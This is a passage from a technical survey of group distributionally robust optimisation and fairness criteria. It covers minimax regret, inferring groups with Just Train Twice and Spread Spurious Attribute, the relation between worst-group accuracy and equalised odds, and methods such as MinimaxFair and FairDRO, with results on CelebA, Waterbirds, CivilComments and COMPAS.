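Training only on the worst-served group gives it the most weight that any reweighting method could, and it didn't help. In the same test for the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, precision was 7.4% instead of 7.5%. The WILDS team concluded that group DRO was unlikely to help either and didn't run it. They suggest that a better model might need information that the officers' forms don't contain.

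Precision also depends on the share of people stopped who had weapons. If police stop one group on weaker grounds, a smaller share of those stopped will have a weapon. The group can then have the lowest precision but also the lowest average loss, because predicting "no weapon" is nearly always right. Group DRO would then not treat it as the worst group.

### Subtracting what no model can avoid

One remedy is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss that any model in the family achieves on that group. The difference is called regret, and minimax regret minimises the largest one:

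$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big], \qquad L_g^* = \min_{\theta'} L_{g}(\theta')$$

With the two noise levels above, this can reverse the choice between two models:

| | Loss, noisier group | Loss, cleaner group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.56 | 0.20 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

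Group DRO selects model 1, whose loss is 0.03 lower than model 2's on the noisier group but 0.25 higher on the cleaner one. Minimax regret selects model 2. The topic baselines of Oren and colleagues and the reference model in DoReMi apply the idea of regret to language models, with an estimate in place of $L_g^*$.

The weak point is the estimate of each group's baseline loss. The obvious way to get one is to train a separate model on each group, but a small group may not have enough examples. Fewer than 4% of the training comments in CivilComments-WILDS mention Black people, and the WILDS team considered this too few to train an accurate model. A baseline from such a model would be too high, so the group's regret would be underestimated and training would give the group too little weight.

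Regret also adds little when each group contains only one label and each baseline comes from a model trained for that group alone. A model that always predicts "blond" has almost no loss on blond men, and one that always predicts "dark" has almost none on dark-haired men. Every baseline is then close to zero, so minimax regret is nearly the same as ordinary group DRO. A useful baseline for these groups has to come from a model that handles both labels, like DoReMi's reference model.

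Whether to subtract a baseline is also a question of fairness, which the mathematics can't settle. Subtracting it treats the baseline loss as nobody's responsibility. If a group's labels are noisy because of biased policing, or its data is uninformative because nobody collected the right measurements, a model can have zero regret and still serve that group badly.

### Wrong and coarse group labels

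Sagawa and colleagues tested how much the annotation matters by giving group DRO the wrong attribute. In CelebA, they replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick. They also added four distractor attributes: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. The five attributes and the hair label make $2^6 = 64$ groups.

Sagawa and colleagues then measured accuracy on the four original groups. They reported a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% with the substitute attribute, compared with 86.7% when group DRO had the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty. The substitute attribute therefore kept 84% of the improvement over ERM. The loss of 7.8 points equals 14 photographs in a test group of 180 and is about twice its standard error.

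Zhou and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on the same data. They divided CelebA into two groups that they had designed to conflict:

| | Dark-haired men | Blond men | Dark-haired women | Blond women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 65,487 | 0 | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| Group 2 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 48,749 | 0 |

Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% with the four correct groups, but only 42.9% with these two groups, compared with 40.1% for ERM. To raise the weight of blond men, group DRO has to raise the weight of the whole second group. Blond men make up under 3% of the images in that group, and every woman in it has dark hair.

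A smaller example from Zhou and colleagues explains why no choice of weights can solve this. A spurious attribute $S$ and a label $Y$ are each 0 or 1, and two groups have the following label frequencies:

| | $S = 0$ | $S = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: share with $Y = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group 2: share with $Y = 1$ | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose both values of $S$ are equally common in each group, and group 1 has weight $q$. In the mixture,

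$$P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0) = \frac{1+q}{2} - \frac{q}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The weight cancels out, so the attribute predicts the label equally well in every mixture of the groups. Group DRO protects against all these mixtures, but they all contain the correlation.

The lipstick groups are different because each contains only one hair colour. Suppose that hardly any men wear lipstick, and that men make up 30% of the blond people without it. Dark-haired people with lipstick are then nearly all women, while many of those without it are men. Some mixture of the two dark-haired groups will also be 30% men. Combining that mixture with the blond people without lipstick gives a distribution in which gender and hair colour are uncorrelated. Sagawa and colleagues' uncertainty set therefore contains such a distribution, even though none of the groups is defined by gender.

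The distractors don't remove any mixtures either, since weighting the parts of a divided group in their original proportions recreates it. But they make estimates for the smaller groups less reliable, because they spread the 1,387 blond men over as many as 32 groups, with an average of 43 images in each.

An annotation error is therefore less harmful if the groups still separate the labels and the substitute attribute is related to the true one. The conflicting CelebA groups were deliberately adversarial, and few people would form them by accident, but group DRO did almost as badly with the dialect groups, which are a natural choice. Zhou and colleagues also formed groups by automatically sorting the tweets into eight clusters of similar meaning. Group DRO did almost as badly with these, scoring 32.8%, slightly below ERM.

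Group-conditional DRO assigns weights to examples within each group as well as to the groups themselves. It periodically sorts each group's examples by loss and gives extra weight to those with the highest loss. In larger groups, a smaller fraction of examples gets this extra weight, because the method is meant to find a small part of a large group on which the model performs poorly.

| Data and training groups | ERM | Group DRO | Group-conditional DRO |
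|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, conflicting groups | 40.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI, conflicting groups | 70.8 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Tweets, dialects | 34.3 | 35.2 | 48.4 |
| Tweets, clusters | 34.3 | 32.8 | 45.1 |

These are worst-group accuracies over the correct groups. The gains came with lower average accuracy than group DRO had on the same groups, by 6.5 points on CelebA and over 7 on the tweets. On the tweets, the results also varied by almost 7 points between runs. Zhou and colleagues trained with the faulty groups but chose the settings using validation data that had the correct ones.

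### Overlapping groups and several attributes

The group DRO objective is still well defined when groups overlap, as they do in CivilComments-WILDS, because each group has its own average loss. But the usual algorithm assigns each example to only one group. Training on the identity groups would also ignore comments that mention none of the eight identities, unless those comments had their own group.

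Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by training on simpler groups than those they test on. The WILDS team first grouped the training comments only by label, as toxic or non-toxic. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%, about the same as equal sampling (69.2%).

Among non-toxic comments, that group DRO model was least accurate on those that mentioned Black people, at 72.2%. The team therefore divided each label by whether the comment mentioned Black people. When they trained with these four groups, worst-group accuracy fell to 66.2% with equal sampling and rose to 70.0% with group DRO, though the gain was well within the variation between runs. Accuracy improved slightly on comments that mentioned Black people but fell on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mentioned LGBTQ people.

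That division could not have helped much anyway. The model's lowest accuracy, averaged over runs, was 69.2%, on toxic comments that mentioned Christians, so even a perfect score on comments about Black people would have left it unchanged.

Liu and colleagues divided each label by whether the comment mentioned any of the eight identities, and group DRO scored 69.9%. Three quite different divisions gave almost the same result. All three use the label, and toxic comments are the rarer class, so most of the improvement over ERM's 56.0% probably comes from balancing the labels.

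A classifier can be accurate on two overlapping groups but inaccurate on the examples that belong to both. Suppose 1,000 comments mention women, 1,000 mention Muslims and 50 mention both. A classifier could get all 50 wrong and still be 95% accurate on each group. Making every combination of the eight identities a group would reveal these errors, but with two labels it would create 512 groups, many of them nearly empty.

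Several spurious attributes cause the same growth in numbers. If attribute $i$ has $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ values, the number of groups is

$$|\mathcal{Y}| \times \prod_i |\mathcal{A}_i|$$

Ten two-valued attributes and two labels make 2,048 groups. If gender were one of the ten in CelebA, the blond men would fall into 512 groups averaging 2.7 images each. A network can easily memorise three images, and their average loss is a very poor estimate of the loss on other people with the same attributes, so the largest of 2,048 such averages would mostly reflect chance.

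The molecule data in WILDS, on which group DRO did worse than ERM, come close to this extreme. They have 44,930 training groups, one for each molecular structure, with an average of 7.8 molecules per group. One problem for group DRO is that the test set contains new structures. The WILDS team also point out that methods like group DRO are meant for groups with a decent number of examples.

Leaving an attribute out of the group definitions avoids tiny groups, but it removes the protection against a network relying on that attribute. If the lighting in the photographs were also correlated with hair colour, groups based on gender wouldn't stop a network from using lighting to predict hair colour. Someone with limited data has to decide which correlations are most likely to change after training, and the training data alone can't determine that.

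### Inferring the groups from a model's mistakes

Annotating an attribute for every training example is expensive, and sometimes privacy rules forbid it. One way around this is to let a model's errors indicate which examples need more weight. Just Train Twice does so in four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set $E$.
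3. Make a new training set in which each example from $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on this set with ERM.

The second network minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Training of the first network must stop early, because a network that fits the whole training set has an empty error set. On Waterbirds, the second network's worst-group accuracy was high when the first had trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and lower when the first had trained for much less or much more.

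Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO across the four standard data sets, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. But the gain depends on the ERM baseline, and it almost disappeared against the better-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues.

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassifies 49 of the 56 waterbirds over land (87.5%), but these make up only 19% of the error set. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that more than half of the set is waterbirds over water, which follow the spurious correlation. The network misclassifies many of these because waterbirds are the rarer class.

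This accidental class balancing helps. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds over water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each example in the set with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the group proportions, and the particular images it selects hardly matter.

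A related approach, CVaR DRO (named after conditional value at risk, a measure from finance), minimises the average loss of the worst-fitted fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples, and reselects those examples at every step. On Waterbirds, the selected examples sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds over land, and worst-group accuracy was 75.9%. Just Train Twice also did worse when Liu and colleagues updated its error set often. Accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 88.6% with one every 50.

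Hard examples can be misleading, sometimes because their labels are wrong. *DORO* (2021) reports that training that focuses on the worst-fitted examples was unstable on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, because those examples include a disproportionate number of outliers. Removing the outliers made training stable, and flipping some labels made it unstable again.

Just Train Twice has the same weakness, because a network stopped early will misclassify most mislabelled examples. The Waterbirds error set has about 257 images. If 5% of the training labels were wrong, up to 240 mislabelled images could be added to it, and the second network would train on each of them $\lambda$ times.

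### Predicting the attribute

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, make more direct use of the annotations that researchers already need for validation. Instead of guessing the groups from errors, they train a network to predict the attribute:

1. Divide the annotated examples into two parts, one for training the attribute predictor and one for checking it.
2. Divide the unannotated training set too, and hold out the part whose attributes the predictor will guess.
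3. Train the predictor on the annotated examples. Where it is confident about an unannotated example, treat its own guess as the correct answer and train on that as well.
4. Repeat the process with other parts held out, until every training example has a predicted attribute.
5. Combine the predicted attributes with the true labels to form groups, and run group DRO on them.

In the third step, the predictor soon becomes confident about common groups and can end up training almost entirely on them. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that the predictor trains on about the same number of examples from each. In a CelebA experiment with very few annotations, blond men made up 0.7% of the confident guesses with a single threshold and 29.5% of the guesses used for training with separate thresholds.

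The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent. Every method in it used annotated validation data to choose its settings.

| Method | Attribute labels used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | None | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 5% of validation set | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
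| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | Whole training set | 89.2 | 88.5 | 76.6 | 69.1 |

With the full validation set, the method matches group DRO on all four data sets. The MultiNLI result is less useful in practice than it looks, because a program can find the negation words without human annotation.

The most surprising row is the one with 5% of the validation set. For CelebA that is 993 photographs, including eight of blond men. Nam and colleagues found that the resulting predictor classified 75.7% of blond men as men and 92.7% of blond women as women. Because blond women are far more numerous, at these rates the predicted group of "blond men" would contain about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Group DRO still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. As in the lipstick experiment, the group doesn't need to consist only of men, as long as men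 are much more common in it than among blond people in general.

Assigning each example to its most likely group discards information about how certain the predictor was. Probabilistic group labels keep it. If $p_{ig}$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, the group's loss becomes

$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i p_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i p_{ig}}$$

Suppose two photographs of blond people have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, and the predictor gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that they show men. The loss for blond men is then the weighted average $(0.9 \times 1.2 + 0.3 \times 0.2)/1.2 = 0.95$, and the loss for blond women is 0.33. If the probabilities are accurate, these averages estimate the true group losses without bias, even though the group of each photograph is uncertain. An overconfident predictor gives probabilities near 0 or 1, which brings back the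 errors of hard assignment.

### The annotations that remain necessary

Just Train Twice and Spread Spurious Attribute both need annotated validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. These lower scores are both below those of ERM with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' finding that group information matters most for model selection.

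Fairly few annotations can be enough. Just Train Twice still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images. With half as many, it scored 76.0%, while Spread Spurious Attribute scored 87.1%. If nobody has annotated the attribute, Yang and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the accuracy of the worst class, which needs only the labels.

Methods from 2026 have reduced the need for annotations but have not eliminated it. For example, collecting the reference set that Jo and colleagues use still requires knowing which groups are at risk.

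Another option is to group examples by records that already come with the data, such as the camera that took a photograph or the laboratory plate that held a sample of cells. These records take no extra work to obtain, but they may not correspond to anything that misleads the model. In one comparison in *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), group DRO scored 52.5% when the groups were cell lines and 42.3% when they were plates. The paper's explanation is that groups need to be relevant to the task, and that very fine divisions fragment the training.

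## How worst-group accuracy and equalised odds use the same error rates

Worst-group accuracy and equalised odds depend on the same error rates when each group is one combination of label and attribute value. Two labels and two attribute values give four such rates. The match doesn't hold when groups are defined by attribute alone, because each group then mixes labels.

### The four rates

A classifier gets a positive example right when it predicts 1. Its accuracy on the positives with attribute value $a$ is therefore the true positive rate for $a$. It gets a negative example right when it predicts 0, so its accuracy on the negatives is the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four:

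$$w = \min\{\text{TPR}_0,\ \text{TPR}_1,\ \text{TNR}_0,\ \text{TNR}_1\}$$

Equalised odds requires the two true positive rates to match and the two true negative rates to match. *NeuFair* (2024) measures how far a classifier falls short by the larger of the two differences, the equalised-odds gap:

$$\Delta = \max\{|\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1|,\ |\text{TNR}_0-\text{TNR}_1|\}$$

Definitions normally use false positive rates in the second term, but the difference is the same size either way.

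Sagawa and colleagues report error rates for the bird classifier. With waterbirds as the positives, these give true positive rates of 0.95 over water and 0.60 over land, a difference of 0.35, and true negative rates of 0.996 over land and 0.79 over water, a difference of 0.206. The equalised odds gap is the larger difference, 0.35, and the worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four rates, 0.60. The gap compares backgrounds only within the same type of bird, whereas worst-group accuracy also compares waterbirds with landbirds.

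With three or more labels, group accuracies are no longer enough to determine whether a model satisfies equalised odds. In *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) use a criterion that requires the accuracy on each label to be the same for every attribute value, and note that it is equivalent to equalised odds only for two labels. In MultiNLI, for example, a model might classify 80% of contradictions correctly both with and without a negation word. If it mistakes the rest for entailments in one case and for neutral pairs in the other, it still violates equalised odds.

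There is also a problem when an attribute has many values, because the largest difference between any two groups depends only on the highest and lowest scores, as Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) point out in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have the same gap and the same minimum as 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Sheng and colleagues propose measures that use every group's score, including the Gini index of inequality from economics. It is 0.07 for the first set of accuracies and 0.08 for the second, so the second looks slightly less equal. Calculated from the error rates, however, it is 0.32 for the first set and 0.17 for the second, which reverses the order. The largest difference is the same whether we calculate it from accuracies or error rates.

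### A high minimum limits the gap

All four rates lie between $w$ and 1, so no two of them can differ by more than $1-w$:

$$\Delta \le 1 - w$$

For the bird classifier, the limit is 0.40, slightly above the actual gap of 0.35. A classifier reaches the limit if it makes no errors on the other group with the worst group's label. The best group DRO model of Sagawa and colleagues has a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, so its gap on the same test images can't be above 0.086.

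Average accuracy gives no comparable guarantee. If a classifier got every waterbird over land wrong and every other image right, its average accuracy would be 98.8% with groups weighted by their share of the training data, but its equalised odds gap would be 1.

Group DRO minimises a loss rather than an error rate, but a similar limit on the gap applies. When a two-label classifier gets an example wrong, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that example is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A group's error rate is therefore at most its average loss divided by 0.69. If the highest group loss on test data is 0.2, the gap is at most 0.29. Group DRO thus lowers an upper bound on the gap, but the gap itself can still increase within that bound.

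An equalised odds gap of 0 does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. A classifier that labels every bird a landbird has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1 on both backgrounds, so its gap is 0 and its worst-group accuracy is also 0. A classifier that labels each bird at random with equal probability also has a gap of 0, with a worst-group accuracy of 0.5.

This is a problem for anyone who reports the gap next to ordinary accuracy. Jung and colleagues note that 75.2% of the people in the "adult" income data have the negative label, so predicting "negative" for everyone gives an accuracy of 75.2% and a gap of 0. They instead report accuracy averaged equally over the groups, which would be 50% for that predictor.

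### Better for every group but less equal

Even between two useful classifiers, the one with the smaller gap may be worse for everybody:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, first attribute value | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| True positive rate, second attribute value | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| True negative rate, first attribute value | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| True negative rate, second attribute value | 0.80 | 0.85 |
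| Worst-group accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0 | 0.20 |

Model B is more accurate on all four groups, but only model A satisfies equalised odds. Levelling down could shrink B's gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. For example, randomly changing 21% of positive predictions to negative for people with the second attribute value would lower their true positive rate from 0.95 to 0.75 and raise their true negative rate to 0.88, leaving a gap of 0.03.

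### Minimax models and equal errors

Diana and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for models that have the same error on every group. Let $h^*$ be a minimax model, and let $h'$ be any model from the same class whose error is $g'$ on every group. Then for each group $k$,

$$\epsilon_k(h^*) \ \le\ \max_j \epsilon_j(h^*) \ \le\ \max_j \epsilon_j(h') \ =\ g'$$

The second inequality holds because $h^*$ minimises the highest group error. Each group's error is therefore no higher under the minimax model than under any equal-error model.

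Equalising risk across groups doesn't always raise the worst group's risk. Martinez and colleagues note in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) that a classifier with equal group risks is minimax if it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other classifier improves one group without making another worse.

Suppose there are only two groups, and the first has the higher error under a minimax model. Then no other model can have a lower error on that group, because using such a model for a small random fraction of cases would reduce the highest error, which contradicts the definition of minimax. The only way to make the two errors equal is therefore to raise the second group's error.

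Diana and colleagues' algorithm, MinimaxFair, is based on much the same game as group DRO. It starts by setting each group's weight to that group's share of the data. In every round, it trains a complete model to minimise the weighted error, whereas group DRO takes only one gradient step. It then updates the weights by the same exponential rule. Unlike group DRO, it keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each prediction.

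Randomising helps when no single model is best for every point. In the earlier example of two points whose losses are lowest at different parameter values, the best single value gave a loss of 0.6 on both. Tossing a coin to choose between those two values gives each point an expected loss of 0.5.

With $K$ groups, the highest group error comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after $\ln K/(2\epsilon^2)$ rounds. For four groups and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 6,900 rounds. This bound assumes that the algorithm finds the model with the lowest weighted error in each round. It can do this exactly for linear regression, but no efficient method is known for minimising classification error, so the algorithm is a heuristic there.

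Diana and colleagues used COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, to compare a minimax model with one trained to have equal errors across groups. Both methods protected groups defined by race and groups defined by sex at the same time, and both used the same type of classifier. The minimax model's highest group error was about 0.325, and its errors on other groups were as low as 0.295. Under the equal-error model, every group had an error between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the group with the highest minimax error did at least five percentage points worse. These are errors on the training data, so they compare what the two methods optimise, not how well the models generalise.

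The increase in error was smaller in a regression task that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Moving from the minimax model to the equal-error model raised the errors for winter and autumn and left those for spring and summer unchanged.

### When errors differ between the labels

The proof needs a single error rate $g'$ that applies to every group. Equalised odds is less strict, because the error on positives may differ from the error on negatives. Consider two models that both satisfy it:

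| | Error on positives, both attribute values | Error on negatives, both attribute values | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal across labels | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Minimax over the four groups | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The minimax model is more accurate on positives than the equalised-odds model but four times as likely to misclassify a negative. Its highest group error can never exceed that of a model satisfying equalised odds, though its error on some groups may be higher. The better choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common each label is. The equalised-odds model has the lower average error unless positives make up more than 60% of the data.

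A different optimisation problem restores the dominance. It minimises the larger of the two error rates on positives, over all models whose error rate on negatives is at most 0.05 for both attribute values. The first model in the table meets this condition, so the solution's error rate on positives is at most 0.30 for both attribute values. The solution is therefore at least as good as the first model on all four groups.

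A related version of Diana and colleagues' algorithm minimises overall error while keeping every group's false positive rate below a chosen limit. Minimising the worst false positive rate alone would be pointless, since predicting "negative" for everyone brings it to zero. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a worst false positive rate of about 0.37. Limiting that rate to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and limiting it to zero gave 0.44.

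Applying the original theorem to attribute-only groups doesn't solve the problem either. If half of the examples with one attribute value are positive and a tenth of those with the other are, the first model in the table has overall error rates of 0.175 and 0.075 on the two groups. It satisfies equalised odds but isn't an equal-error model, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### When positive predictions are scarce

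The case for model B over model A assumes that a correct prediction for one group takes nothing away from another. This isn't true of limited resources such as hospital appointments or places on a school programme. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study decisions where only a fixed share of people can receive a positive prediction. They measure a group's benefit by its true positives per member, and maximise the benefit of the group that benefits least.

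They prove that all groups then benefit equally, provided that capacity is below one half, every group could always use more places, and the set of models is rich enough to move places between groups. If benefits were unequal, moving a few places from a better-off group to the worst-off one would raise the minimum. A group's benefit is its share of positives multiplied by its true positive rate. If the groups have equal shares of positives, equal benefits mean equal true positive rates, which is the half of equalised odds known as equal opportunity.

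However, if 20% of one group and 10% of another are ill, equal true positive rates mean finding twice as many ill people per member in the first group, so the two criteria disagree. Bachmat and Livni Navon add that the criteria would agree again if a group's benefit were its true positive rate. That rate is the group's accuracy on positives, which worst-group accuracy uses. The result doesn't involve false positive rates, so it covers only part of equalised odds.

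Equalising error rates can greatly reduce the number of ill people a clinic sees. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 ill people in each group. In the first group, a model can identify 100 people who are each 90% likely to be ill. In the second, it can't distinguish ill people from healthy ones, so everyone has a 10% chance of being ill.

| Rule | Appointments, first group | Appointments, second group | Ill people seen |
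|---|---|---|---|
| Most ill people seen | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Equal true positive rates | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Requiring equal true positive rates sends nine tenths of the appointments to the group about which the model has the least information. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that such a rule can find an arbitrarily small fraction of the true positives that the best allocation finds. For groups of equal size, proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' benefits. With two such groups, it always finds at least half as many true positives as the best allocation, apart from a small term for errors in the model's probabilities.

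### Settling ties between minimax models

Minimax leaves many choices between models undecided when there are more than two groups. For example, an error of 0.20 in all four groups has the same maximum as errors of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, although the second set is better. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) note in *Maximin Relative Improvement* that group DRO guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no other model is better for every group at once, but another may be better for some groups and equal for the rest.

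If the loss is strictly convex in the parameters, there can be only one minimax model. If two models tied, averaging their parameters would give a lower worst-group loss. Neural network losses aren't strictly convex in the parameters, and neither is classification error.

In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) break ties between minimax models by repeating the minimax rule. From the models with the lowest worst-group error, they keep those with the lowest second-highest group error, then those with the lowest third-highest, and so on. Their earlier algorithm chose the minimax model with the lowest overall error, which could favour a large group that already had a low error rate.

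The rule is very sensitive to small mistakes. In one of their examples, a model can be any random mixture of two classifiers, where $\alpha$ is a tiny positive number:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 0.5 + 2α | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 + α | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the first classifier satisfies the exact rule, because any use of the second raises the highest error above 0.5. But overestimating the best possible highest error by $\alpha$ makes the equal mixture acceptable, and its lower second-highest error then makes it the preferred choice. Group 3's error jumps from 0 to 0.25, however small $\alpha$ is. Estimates from real data are never exact, so *Lexicographically Fair Learning* uses a looser definition, which accepts a model if it satisfies the rule for some small slack at each stage.

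A limit on the second-highest error is also awkward to optimise. If one classifier has errors of 0.5 and 0 on two groups, and another has errors of 0 and 0.5, each has a second-highest error of 0, but an equal mixture of them has a second-highest error of 0.25. The algorithm therefore limits the sum of any two groups' errors, then of any three, and so on, because a mixture of classifiers that meet these limits also meets them. Sixteen groups have 65,535 such limits, but the algorithm can find the one that a model exceeds most by sorting the groups by error.

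Han and colleagues apply the same ordering to relative improvement, a proportional alternative to the regret criterion discussed earlier. A group's relative improvement is the shared model's gain over a simple baseline, divided by the gain the best model for that group alone would achieve. When they predicted income from age in North Dakota, minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, meaning the model's predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline's. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57%. They leave open how to compute the lexicographic version efficiently for many groups.

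### Using group weights to reduce the gap

Jung and colleagues' method, FairDRO, uses the machinery of group DRO to reduce a quantity close to the equalised-odds gap. The quantity is the largest difference in accuracy between attribute values, averaged over the labels. For the bird classifier it is the average of 0.35 and 0.206, or 0.278. FairDRO sets up a separate worst-case problem for each label:

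$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y}\ \max_{q^y \in \mathcal{Q}_\rho}\ \sum_a q^y_a\, L_{y,a}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{y,a}$ is the error on the group with label $y$ and attribute $a$. The weights for each label sum to one, and $\rho$ sets how far they can differ from equal weights. The weights can be negative, unlike in group DRO.

For an attribute with two values, the inner maximum works out to

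$$\frac{L_{y,0}+L_{y,1}}{2}\ +\ \frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{2}\,\big|L_{y,0}-L_{y,1}\big|$$

which is the average error plus a penalty on the difference. The worse group gets a weight of $(1+\sqrt\rho)/2$ and the better one $(1-\sqrt\rho)/2$. At $\rho = 1$ the weights are 1 and 0, so the method is ordinary group DRO within each label. Above that, the better group has a negative weight, and raising its error lowers the objective.

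This is levelling down, and it gives a lower FairDRO objective when $\rho$ is large enough. The objective is 0.25 for model A and $0.15 + 0.05\sqrt\rho$ for model B, so FairDRO selects A once $\rho$ exceeds 4, even though B is better for every group. Jung and colleagues searched values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 100.

FairDRO samples equally from all groups and recalculates the group weights from the errors after each pass through the training data. It moves only partway to the new weights each time because they would otherwise oscillate. Classification error has no useful gradient, so the network trains on cross-entropy instead.

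The table compares FairDRO with simpler versions of the method. Each cell gives the accuracy gap averaged over labels, then the worst-group accuracy, both in percent. "Balanced ERM" weights all groups equally, so it corresponds to the reweighting baseline from earlier sections.

| Method | Adult (income) | COMPAS | UTKFace (age) | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced ERM | 6.8 / 76.9 | 14.5 / 50.8 | 19.4 / 61.0 | 12.2 / 61.3 |
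| Group DRO | 6.2 / 78.6 | 6.7 / 57.6 | 18.2 / 61.0 | 12.6 / 69.7 |
| Group DRO within each label | 5.9 / 77.7 | 6.4 / 53.6 | 14.5 / 63.8 | 9.2 / 71.5 |
| FairDRO without negative weights | 5.8 / 77.4 | 6.4 / 53.9 | 13.8 / 66.5 | 7.9 / 67.2 |
| FairDRO | 2.0 / 75.6 | 5.2 / 53.9 | 14.3 / 65.8 | 7.1 / 62.9 |

On CivilComments, with five ethnic categories as the attribute, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than eight points but barely changed the gap. FairDRO cut the gap by five points but raised worst-group accuracy by less than two. On Adult, FairDRO's worst-group accuracy was lower than balanced ERM's. Jung and colleagues chose the settings that gave the smallest gap while keeping at least 95% of balanced ERM's accuracy, which favours a small gap over high worst-group accuracy.

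Negative weights account for most of the reduction in the gap on Adult, where they lowered it from 5.8 to 2.0 points but also lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. On CivilComments they lowered worst-group accuracy by over four points and narrowed the gap by less than one, which is well within the variation between runs. The version that applies group DRO within each label looks like the better choice on CivilComments, with the highest worst-group accuracy in the column and a smaller gap than ordinary group DRO. UTKFace has three age classes, so its gap isn't quite equalised odds, but FairDRO also reduced a measure that counts every kind of mistake, from 13.8 to 11.1 points.

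On CelebA, accuracy and equality improved together. FairDRO reduced the gap from 14.2 to 2.6 points, while accuracy averaged equally over the four groups rose from 85.8% to 88.0%.

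## When robustness to spurious correlations implies equalised odds

On some data sets, FairDRO reduced the equalised-odds gap but lowered worst-group accuracy. Under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, these two goals do not conflict, because the classifier most robust to a changing spurious correlation also satisfies equalised odds.

### Causal and anti-causal tasks

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Pneumonia (the label $Y$) affects a chest X-ray (the image $X$), and so does the patient's sex (the attribute $A$). Predicting $Y$ from $X$ here is called an anti-causal task, because the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. Waterbirds is also anti-causal, since the bird and the background determine the picture. In a causal task, the arrow runs from the input to the label. An example is predicting how many readers will vote a product review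 helpful from its text, since the text influences their votes.

A label and an attribute can be correlated even if neither causes the other. If one hospital treats many women with pneumonia and another examines mostly healthy men, sex will predict pneumonia in their pooled data.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, ask what happens when this link changes after training. They consider every distribution of the form

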